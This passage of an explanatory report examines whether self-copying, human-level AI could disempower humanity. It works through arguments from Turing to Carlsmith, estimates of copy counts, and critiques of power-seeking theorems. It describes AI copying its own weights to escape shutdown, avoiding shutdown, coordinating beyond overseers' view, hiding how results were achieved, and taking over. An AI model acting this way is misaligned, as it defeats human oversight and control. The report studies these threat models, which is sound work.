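# Would human-level AI that can copy itself be a dangerous new species? The arguments and the risk estimates

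## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The second species argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people would be in the same position relative to us as we are relative to other animals, and that this would be dangerous. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In September 2026, warnings from inside the AI industry revived the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control and threaten human survival, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

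Most versions begin with machines far more intelligent than any person. A more modest version begins with AI that is only about as able as people are, and derives the danger from the fact that software can multiply. It has six steps:

1. AI reaches average human ability across the economy.
2. Making AI is part of the economy.
3. So AI can make and run more AI.
4. The resulting population can outgrow the human one, and its members may come to surpass people in ability.
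5. Some of these systems may have aims that conflict with ours, and may act on them.
6. So the risk to humanity is not negligible.

The risk in step 6 is disempowerment, meaning humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Extinction is the extreme case, but people could also survive much as animals do in a nature reserve, with no say in what happens to the land.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what AI could do, while step 5 concerns what it would do and needs a different kind of evidence. The usual reason for believing step 5 is the possibility of an alignment failure, a technical failure in which a trained AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such an aim may be harmless in itself, but the worry is that very different aims can all lead to power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown as a means to some other aim. A person who accepts steps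 1 to 4 can still think the danger is small if they doubt step 5.

Step 6 also depends on an unstated premise, that the AI with conflicting aims would win. This is again a question of ability, but relative to everyone else's. The word "some" in step 5 matters because, if only a few systems among millions have hostile aims, people and the other AI systems may be able to stop them. Steps 4 and 5 also use the word "may", so no particular probability follows from them until someone estimates how likely each step is.

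### Average ability and the economy

Human-level AI performs about as well as an average person across most kinds of mental work, and this definition creates a difficulty for step 1. The average person cannot design a computer chip or train a large language model, so an AI that was no better than the average person at anything would be of little use in making more AI. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is no more exact. ABC News calls it a loosely defined term for AI that equals or outdoes people at a wide variety of mental work.

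Step 3 therefore follows only on a stronger reading of step 1, in which AI matches the average chip designer at designing chips and the average electrician at wiring a data centre. Such AI is economically general, meaning that it can do most paid jobs, including those involved in making AI. Some of those jobs are manual, so a model could be human-level but not economically general if it had no robots to direct. People who disagree about how close human-level AI is may simply be reading step 1 differently.

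### Three meanings of "building copies"

Step 3 is also ambiguous, because "making more AI" can refer to three different processes. To tell them apart, it helps to know that an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Copying the file copies the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and the same weights can run as any number of instances, given enough computers.

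The easiest way to get more AI is to start more instances on existing computers. AI companies routinely do this as demand rises, and the AI doesn't have to initiate it. A company with spare chips can double its instances overnight, much faster than a hospital could double its trained surgeons. The number of suitable chips limits the number of instances, but that limit may be high. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it.

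An AI copies itself when it puts its weights on another computer and starts a working instance there without human help. To do this, it needs access to its own weights, which developers have good reason to guard, and a powerful enough computer that it has rented or broken into. Self-copying changes who controls the computers the AI runs on, not how many computers exist, so it matters mainly for whether people can switch the AI off.

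Self-sufficient reproduction is far more demanding. It requires AI and machines to make everything that more AI needs, including chips, power and robots, without human labour. They would have to run and repair the mines, chemical works and chip factories themselves. It is the only one of the three processes that much resembles what a living species does.

Running more instances on existing computers is enough for a weak reading of step 3 and for much of step 4. AI workers could come to outnumber people without any AI copying itself, as long as companies kept buying chips and human workers kept making them. Step 5 does not depend on self-copying either, because an instance can have unintended aims whether it is in its developer's data centre or has escaped.

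Self-copying matters in getting from step 5 to step 6, because people who control all the computers can in principle stop all the instances. An AI that had spread to other machines could get around this, as could one so useful that nobody was willing to turn it off. Self-sufficient reproduction matters most for outcomes in which people are gone, because an AI that wiped out humanity while it still relied on human electricians would not run for long. Disempowerment short of extinction does not require it, since AI might control humanity's future while people still staffed the power stations.

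Evidence about one of these processes can be poor evidence about another. For example, showing that a model can move its weights to a rented server would be very weak evidence that AI could run a mine.

### "Species" as an analogy

The word "species" is an analogy here, because biologists group organisms into species by descent and by which of them can breed together, and that classification doesn't cover software. Like a species, AI systems could be very numerous, could make more of themselves, and would compete with people for resources such as electricity, land and money. The comparison is most useful in steps 3 and 4, which depend on these features.

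The species analogy does not extend to descent, bodies or evolved drives. An AI model has no biological ancestors and no single body that ages and dies, and the same model can run in ten thousand places at once. The absence of evolved drives matters most for the argument. Animals fear death and defend territory because those that did neither left fewer offspring. Developers train models to do things that customers and researchers want. Calling AI a species does not show whether that training produces anything like a survival drive, so the analogy is weakest at step 5.

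Some writers take the biology more literally. In *A New Form Of Life*, William Haseltine (2026) holds that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology rather than philosophy or religion. Even if he is right, this is little evidence that AI is dangerous, because harmless things such as grass are also alive.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) draw a friendlier picture from the same science in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They point out that the major transitions in the history of life, such as the rise of multicellular organisms, were highly social. They suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that can together do more than any one model, and that people will have to learn to govern and live within this network. Their picture includes the large numbers of step 4 but not the rivalry of step 5. Partnerships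 and rivalries are both common in nature, so a biological comparison cannot settle which to expect.

### From Turing to Engels

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, set out the part of the argument about capability in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He imagined a machine that learns from experience under a schoolmaster, who has one key for pleasure and another for pain. If such machines were possible, he thought, they would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave no reason why the machines would want control, and wrote as if it would simply pass to the abler party.

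Turing himself compared machines with other species in another BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. He thought that even if people kept the machines in their place, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel deeply humbled. He likened the danger to that of the pig or the rat superseding us. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, he said, but nobody worries about it because people have lived alongside pigs and rats for so long without the animals growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. Less than a decade later, as ABC News recounts, the mathematician Norbert Wiener added a claim about the machines' aims, warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people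 would not be able to stop them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this comparison the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes his description of it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people can destroy their forests, even without hating them.

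Russell left his problem open, but AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about AI risk, turned the comparison into a deduction. It has three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value; and AI will be that species. The second step combines the claim that humans will lose control with the claim that the future will lose most of its value. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a premise about what the new holders of power would want. The same page quotes a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that includes such a premise. He wrote that if two species both want to be dominant, they are going to have conflict, so his version applies only if the AI wants dominance.

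A fuller statement came in 2020 from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defended the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim at outcomes we would not want and trade off against our own goals.
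- The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo's first premise is much stronger than step 1 because it concerns superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The two arguments overlap in his account of the transition from human level to superintelligence. He expected interactions between many AGIs to be important in this transition, in the form of replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement (AI improving AI).

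Ngo also ranked his premises by his confidence in them. He was most confident that people will build such AIs, then that misaligned ones would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. Except for the first premise, he was ranking conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has happened. His confidence that AI would gain control, for example, assumes that the AI already exists and has misaligned goals. He was less confident about AI's goals than about its capabilities, and he allowed that his arguments about goals might rely too much on anthropomorphism. He added that human success came from our "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence, and nobody has shown that AI must have such a drive.

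The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He likes this version as a way to prompt an intuition and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, but he warns that it is "very far from airtight logic". People often make the same point by comparing AGIs to aliens on their way to Earth, though Carlsmith notes the obvious difference that we get to build these aliens. In a footnote, he says that if there were time, he might add that nobody will have the power to stop superintelligent AIs if their goals turn out to clash with what is good for people. That last condition covers everything in step 5. He refers readers to his other work for a more rigorous treatment.

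In September 2026 Josh Engels brought the comparison to a wider public in an interview with the BBC. He had recently left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, a nonprofit that studies potential threats from AI. He said that in some ways it is better to see AI as a second species, to which people are practically giving life, than as a technology. He also thinks such a species would have many ways to gradually strip humanity of its influence, according to a Russian report on the interview, *AI may become a new species that humans cannot control* (Lavrentyeva, 2026). His warning covers the next five years, according to *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (Hindustan Times, 2026). His experience in AI safety is a reason to take his alarm seriously, but his argument, like Carlsmith's, is that the danger comes if people fail to bring the aims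 of AI into line with human interests.

### Low and near-zero estimates

Ngo used an illustration borrowed from Russell to argue that even an uncertain risk can deserve serious attention. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt the message and doubt that the aliens were hostile, but they should still put great effort into making the landing go well. However, Ngo warned against using this reasoning to defend AI safety as a major priority if the probability of the risk were much below 1%. He wrote that most researchers in the field thought the probability was much higher, and that if it really were so low, their concepts and arguments probably contained fundamental confusions that they would need to clear up before starting practical safety work.

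In this report, a low estimate is a probability of disempowerment or extinction by AI between 0.1% and a few percent, and a near-zero estimate is one below 0.1%. Moderate doubts about several steps can produce a low estimate, because the probabilities multiply. A near-zero estimate requires strong doubts about several steps or near-certainty that one of them fails. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 can reach either estimate only by doubting step 5 or the unstated premise that the AI would win.

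## Calculations of how many copies could run

How far an AI population could outgrow the human one depends partly on how many copies the available computers can run. Training a model takes far more computing than running one instance of it, because the model works through trillions of words while computers adjust its weights. A person thinking at 380 words a minute, day and night, would take about 5,000 years to get through one trillion words. When training ends, the company can use the same computers to run a great many instances at something like a person's pace.

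The number of copies comes from a single division:

copies = training computation ÷ (computation per instance per second × seconds of running)

If training took 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) and one instance needed 10^14 operations per second, the same amount of computation could run one instance for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. It could also run 320 million copies for a year each. If training took three months, the computers used for it could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, because they would perform 10^30 operations in a quarter of a year.

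### Karnofsky's forecast

These inputs appear in the footnotes to Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which gave the estimate of several hundred million copies. He based them on a report by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, who estimated the computing needs of AI by comparison with the human brain. He imagined a system able to do anything a person can do remotely arriving around 2036. For the computing power needed to run one copy, he used a tenth of the report's central estimate. For training, he used about ten times the computing power the report expected to be available in 2036. Both choices raise the number of copies, but he wrote that the report's central estimates would have given an even larger number at a later date.

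Karnofsky estimated that the copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he took to be about 5 billion, and would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1. He offered this as a simplified example and did not predict that one company would train one system in one enormous run.

A reader who commented on the essay largely accepted the argument but saw a limit to it. The reader's rule of thumb was that if a company spends as much on running a model as on training it, the model will produce about as many words as it learned from, within a factor of ten. By that rule, 320 million years of human-speed thought would require roughly 60 quadrillion words of training data, far more than anyone has collected. The reader therefore expected the number of copies per training budget to level off while the quality of their work kept rising. This limit is looser now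 that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own training material by trial and error.

### The same division with recent figures

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to a mid-2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 is 2,000 times larger. But the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a run of 10^30 operations would come around 2030.

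Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations for each token it generates. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens an hour. An AI may need many more tokens to do an hour of human work, because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On software tasks from METR that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

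Putting these figures into the formula gives the number of copies that Grok 4's training computation could run around the clock for a year:

| Tokens per hour of human work | At 100 billion operations per token | At 600 billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (human thinking speed) | 19 million | 3.2 million |
| 100,000 | 5.7 million | 950,000 |
| 1 million | 570,000 | 95,000 |

The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from how long the model thinks. Longer thinking often produces better work, so whoever owns the computers has to choose between running many copies that think briefly and fewer copies that think longer.

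Even the highest figure is about 17 times lower than Karnofsky's, because the training run is smaller. His estimate that running an instance takes 10^14 operations per second has held up fairly well. It is near the top of the range implied by the figures in the table, which runs from 8 × 10^11 to 1.7 × 10^14.

The counts in the table are probably too high. They combine Grok 4's training run with GPT-5's running costs, and Grok 4 may cost more to run. Chips also tend to waste more capacity when running models than when training them. Epoch AI assumed they reach only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed.

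### Counting from installed chips

The training budget is a good guide to the number of copies only for the first few months, because a company with a valuable model can rent other people's computers. *Counting AGIs* (2024) estimates that number more directly, by dividing all the computing power available for running AI by the amount one AGI needs.

In October 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for OpenAI. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, with an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. At human thinking speed, that would equal the output of 80 million people working eight-hour days. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, it would equal the output of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two approaches gave a middle estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around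 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations per second, gives only about 100,000.

These "workers" could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced seven million employees with them. But the estimate does show that one company already had enough computers to run a very large workforce if the models became good enough.

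Installed AI chips worldwide had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At OpenAI's ratio of about 15 digital workers per chip, they could have run about 220 million digital workers. But no single developer could have used all those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

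Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once at the end of 2027. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could build with the specialised memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027, and multiplied this by the number of agents that one chip can run at once. This gave 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

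So the world may have enough chips for Karnofsky's several hundred million workers almost a decade before the date he gave. But Li and Bye counted hours of agents' work, and they note that its quality varies. Their total also includes every owner's chips, while Karnofsky was considering a single developer.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes fewer but much faster workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million instances at 10 times human speed would do the work of 10 million people. At the upper end, five million instances at 100 times human speed would do the work of 500 million, which matches Karnofsky's total. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.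 This assumes far more than average human ability, so the country would be more formidable than its population alone suggests.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, gave a similar estimate. It projected that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, they would do as much thinking as about 50 million people.

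### How the population could grow

Karnofsky regarded several hundred million copies as a starting point, since existing copies could help add more. Copies that do valuable work would earn money, which their owner could spend on more chips. Copies could also research ways to run AI with less computing, so that the same chips could run more of them.

Rough figures suggest the first part of this loop could be fast. According to Epoch AI, a large data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. At 15 digital workers per chip, each worker requires about $3,400 of equipment. A worker that earned this much in a year, after running costs, would pay for a second one. The range is very wide, however. The equipment would cost about $60,000 per worker at the low end of the estimate for OpenAI and about $80 at the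 high end.

If a population multiplies by g every year, it doubles in this many months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which the formula converts to a doubling time of seven months. According to Epoch AI, growth in the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed from roughly 6 times in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which gives a doubling time of nine months.

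Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that capacity for running agents grew almost twice as much as the chips' raw computing power. Growth of 4.6 times a year means doubling every five and a half months. It takes about ten doublings to get from OpenAI's 7 million digital workers to 8 billion, roughly the number of people on Earth. That would take under five years at this rate, and between seven and eight years at the rate at which computing power grew.

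These are growth rates for an industry that people still run. In Karnofsky's feedback loop, more AI researchers would find more ways to save computing power, so g would rise and each doubling would take less time than the last.

### Chips, memory and power

Even a population of AI workers with plenty of money would have to wait for the memory that new chips need, because the factories are already busy. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its most advanced chip-packaging capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so little is left to divert from other products. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* says that a new memory factory costs $15 to 20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating. Industry forecasts suggest that memory shortages could last through at least 2027.

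Power is a weaker limit at first. The New Carlisle data centre has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At 15 workers per chip, each worker needs about 100 watts, so Karnofsky's population of 300 million would need about 30 gigawatts. The AI chips installed worldwide in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, which brings the total to over 20 gigawatts. Karnofsky's population would need roughly one and a half times that. Unless chips became more efficient, eight billion workers would need about 800 gigawatts, which is more than the United States uses on average.

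The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's overview. Savings from better software can let more copies run on the same chips. But if the best models always use more computation per task and cost more to run, developers may spend the savings on quality, and the number of copies of the best models will grow more slowly than the number of copies of cheaper ones.

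It is also unclear whether customers would pay for so many agents. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye were less sure this would continue. If only a fifth of the computing in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' recent growth would take their revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The result could be a glut of agents, in which case the next round of chips might not be funded.

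These limits make explosive growth within a few months less likely, but they do little to prevent a very large population within a decade. They also leave people with some control, because growth would depend on factories and power stations that people operate.

### Whether numbers amount to strength

Karnofsky argues that an AI population about as large as humanity, with human-like skills and the aim of disempowering people, would threaten civilisation even if none of its members was a genius. The claim depends on the AIs having that aim, a question he deliberately left for later. It also assumes that their numbers would give them power, which is open to doubt.

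One objection to the 2036 scenario is that nobody would know what to do with hundreds of millions of new knowledge workers in a single year. A bank that hired a million analysts at once would first need to decide what each of them should do, who should check their work and which of them could speak to clients. Large numbers of workers are easier to use for simple, repetitive jobs, such as watching camera feeds. Much valuable work also requires steps in the physical world. A new drug needs trials and regulatory approval, and often takes more than ten years to reach patients. The first developer of human-level AI might keep its lead over rivals for only six months to two years.

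Political competition could also leave fewer AI scientists than Karnofsky pictures. If the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI, the winner might use its computers for drones, surveillance and mining before using them for general science. But AI systems in charge of weapons could be dangerous in much smaller numbers, so a person can reject the idea of hundreds of millions of useful AI workers and still think a takeover is plausible.

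Some of the management problem may also solve itself. Companies would have years of practice with weaker AI, and AI managers could supervise AI workers. Scientific research may divide into separate projects more easily than banking does. But there is a mathematical limit to what dividing the work can achieve. If a fraction s of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, then n workers can speed it up by at most:

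speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a tenth of a project must be done sequentially, even a billion workers cannot finish it more than ten times faster than one. The economist Phil Trammell similarly argued, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's overview, that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

Identical copies have a further weakness, which is that they share the same blind spots. A million people with different educations will make different mistakes, and some will notice what others have missed. A million instances of one model learned the same things in the same way. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their combined estimate is only as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

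effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are equivalent to two independent judges, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to ten. Giving the copies different information or instructions would lower the correlation. The formula applies only when all the copies judge the same question, so a million copies could still write a million different programs. But correlated judgment means that a large population could make the same strategic mistake at once, and a trick that fooled one copy might fool most of them.

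Speed may make up for some of these weaknesses. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person can finish sequential reasoning sooner, which adding workers cannot achieve. Speed also reduces the need for management. One million copies at 50 times human speed can do as much thinking as fifty million people, with about 2,500 times fewer pairs of colleagues who might need to talk to each other. Amodei accepts that waiting for the physical world or other software to respond may slow the copies down. Speed would therefore help most in areas such as programming, mathematics and finance, and least in areas such as building factories.

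Copies could also learn from each other in a way that people cannot. A surgeon who learns a new technique has to teach it to other surgeons, who must then practise it. If developers can train what one instance has learned into the shared weights, every later instance starts with it. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could accumulate knowledge much faster than humans and quickly pick up missing skills. Shared training would also correct a blind spot common to all the copies as soon as one instance found it, provided that the developer or the AI recognised the correction as an improvement.

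Copies may also coordinate more easily. Instances of the same model can predict each other's reasoning fairly well, and they do not have careers or families that pull them in different directions. But another reader of Karnofsky's essay replied that the methods AI systems could use to build trust in each other would often help people oversee them. If AI systems planned by email, for example, people could read the emails or pose as an AI and ask about the plans. Easy coordination is therefore a clear advantage only where people cannot see or understand the communication.

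The strength of a hostile group also depends on how many copies belong to it. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw from training would be present in all of them, even if only some situations brought it out. This makes it less likely that only a few copies would have dangerous aims. But the AI population would include more than one model. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Different companies and governments would own them and might use them to watch each other. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not protect people if the AI systems were willing to side with each other against them. Estimates of the number of chips or copies cannot show whether the systems would be willing to do this.

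## Arguments over whether a capable AI population would turn on people

A population of AI workers as large as humanity would be harmless if its members had no reason to act against people. Karnofsky's calculation does not address whether they would have such a reason, and most of the philosophical dispute about the second species argument is over this question.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky thinks people should worry before they know anything about an AI's motives. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that very few things are capable of ending civilisation. Asteroids and other natural disasters rarely come close, or civilisation would not have lasted thousands of years. He concludes that anyone about to build something with that capability should have to explain why it would be safe.

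One difficulty is that many human groups could destroy other groups if they tried. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that most working adults, for example, could band together, kill all the retirees and take their savings. Retirees don't worry about this because they know a lot about working adults, who have parents, expect to grow old and fear the police. Karnofsky could answer that nobody knows as much about future AI, but his argument would then start from ignorance, which is no basis for a probability. The chance of hostility is 50% if "hostile" and "not hostile" are equally likely, but 25% if "not hostile" is split into "obedient", "friendly" and "indifferent" and all four possibilities are treated as equally likely.

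The argument does make a near-zero estimate harder to defend. The probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If a coordinated attempt would succeed half the time, the overall risk is below 0.1% only if the chance of an attempt is below 0.2%. To put the risk that low, someone who accepts Karnofsky's claims about capability would need good evidence for being more than 99.8% sure that no attempt will ever happen. Karnofsky's demand is also easier to defend as a rule for action than as a forecast. A regulator can require a nuclear plant's operator to prove the plant is safe before it opens without thinking a meltdown is likely.

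### From useful power to world domination

People who expect trouble from AI with harmless aims usually cite instrumental convergence, the idea that a few things are useful for almost any aim. For example, a robot can't deliver parcels if it is switched off, and it can deliver more if it has more vans. In a standard statement of the idea from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental values would help agents reach a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

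Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this runs together claims of very different strength:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the third claim is strong enough to support the conclusion. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. People who want a monthly salary also don't usually want to rule the world.

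A defender can reply that a misaligned AI would lack these scruples, but Thorstad answers that this depends on how misaligned it is. An AI that thought it slightly too important for people to drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

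Training does produce misaligned behaviour. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that such examples often come from very simple systems with no understanding of what people wanted, whereas language models have some. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

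That conversation is weak evidence. It shows that the model could explain why the plan was wrong, but a model that can do so might still carry out such a plan. The disagreement is about what an AI will do when a harmful act would help it finish a task, and observing AI agents at work is a better test of this than asking them.

### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They defined an agent's power in a given state as

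power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V − R)

Here V is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and R is the reward for being in the state now. Subtracting R leaves the reward the agent can still collect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the average covers all the goals it might have. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goals one turns out to have.

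Turner and colleagues proved that keeping more options open usually gives an agent more power. An agent that has been shut down has only one option left, so for most goals it would have more power if it stayed on. In a simplified case, an agent must end up in one of 100 states and stay there, and one of those states is being switched off. Across all the ways of assigning 100 different values to the states, being switched off has the highest value in only 1%. An agent that wanted the best state would avoid shutdown in the other 99%.

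Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but did not prove it. Their definition of power applies whatever an agent's goals are, so even an agent that only wanted to help people would gain power by staying on. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that getting rid of people might even reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

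His second objection replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If there are 9,900 such states and 99 others, the same shuffling puts the best state in Dreamland 99% of the time. If this were a good guide to real agents, people could protect themselves by teaching AI about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states were much alike and value them similarly. In that case, we can infer little about what an agent will want from the number of states, which undermines the original result as well.

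The third objection is that training does not pick goals at random, so the number of possible harmful goals does not show that an AI is likely to have one. Similarly, a man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, but listing more crimes he could commit does not make him more likely to commit one.

These objections are convincing against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but defenders still have two good answers. One is that the risk does not require a wide range of agents to seek catastrophic power. Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad targets, claims that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and one model with millions of copies might be enough. This answer also weakens the case for danger, because a few hostile models would be easier to stop than many.

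The other answer replaces the claim about nearly all possible goals with a claim about training. If developers reward an AI for completing long tasks despite obstacles, it may learn to treat a spending limit or a shutdown order as another obstacle. This answer is consistent with Thorstad's conclusion that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about how AI systems learn and what they want. Experiments can test such assumptions.

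His critique therefore removes a reason to expect catastrophe, so someone whose risk estimate rested on the theorem should lower it. But the critique gives no reason to think that AI would be safe.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason for expecting dangerous traits that does not depend on what most possible goals have in common. Natural selection can work on anything that meets three conditions:

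- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble the ones they came from.
- **Differential fitness:** some versions spread more than others.

AI could easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt models to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and replace those that do badly. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. After it goes months without a mistake, managers stop checking its work. Nobody in this story wants an AI that pursues its own interests with little regard for people, which Hendrycks calls a selfish AI.

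How fast this would happen depends on the number of generations. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are unscrupulous and that their numbers grow 5% more per generation than those of the scrupulous ones. After n generations, the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous systems is

ratio = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.05^n

They become the majority after about 94 generations. If each generation is a new model released every three months, that takes over 23 years, long enough for people to notice and respond. If each is a daily update, it takes about three months. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short once AI systems develop their own successors.

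The obvious reply is that people do the selecting, as they did when they turned wolves into dogs. A dog that bit its owner was less likely to have puppies, and a chatbot that insults customers does not last long either. Suppose cheating increases a model's spread by a fraction b, but carries a probability p of getting caught, which reduces its spread by a fraction c. Roughly speaking, selection favours cheating only if

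b > p × c

If cheating increases a model's sales by 5% and developers withdraw any model they catch cheating, cheating models will spread only if their chance of being caught is below about 5% per generation.

The comparison with dogs also shows how human selection can go wrong. Breeders select for what they can see. They bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers could likewise select for good results and get AI that hides how it achieved them. Dog owners also have a reason not to keep dogs that bite, because they are the people most likely to be bitten, but a company may be happy to keep an AI that cheats other people. Hanson thinks AI makers and their customers bear most of the harm from alignment mistakes, which gives them good reason to test for such mistakes. Where outsiders would suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

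Hendrycks calls his story speculative and proposes remedies, including better-designed motives for AI and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument supports a gradual loss of control more than a revolt. A system could spread widely by being useful and flattering, without planning to rule anyone. People could still lose control of their future if they kept giving such systems more decisions to make.

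### Weak goals and small differences in values

Most of the arguments so far depend on an AI's aims guiding everything it does. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions this and much else. She considers AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so many of her doubts apply more strongly to AI of average human ability.

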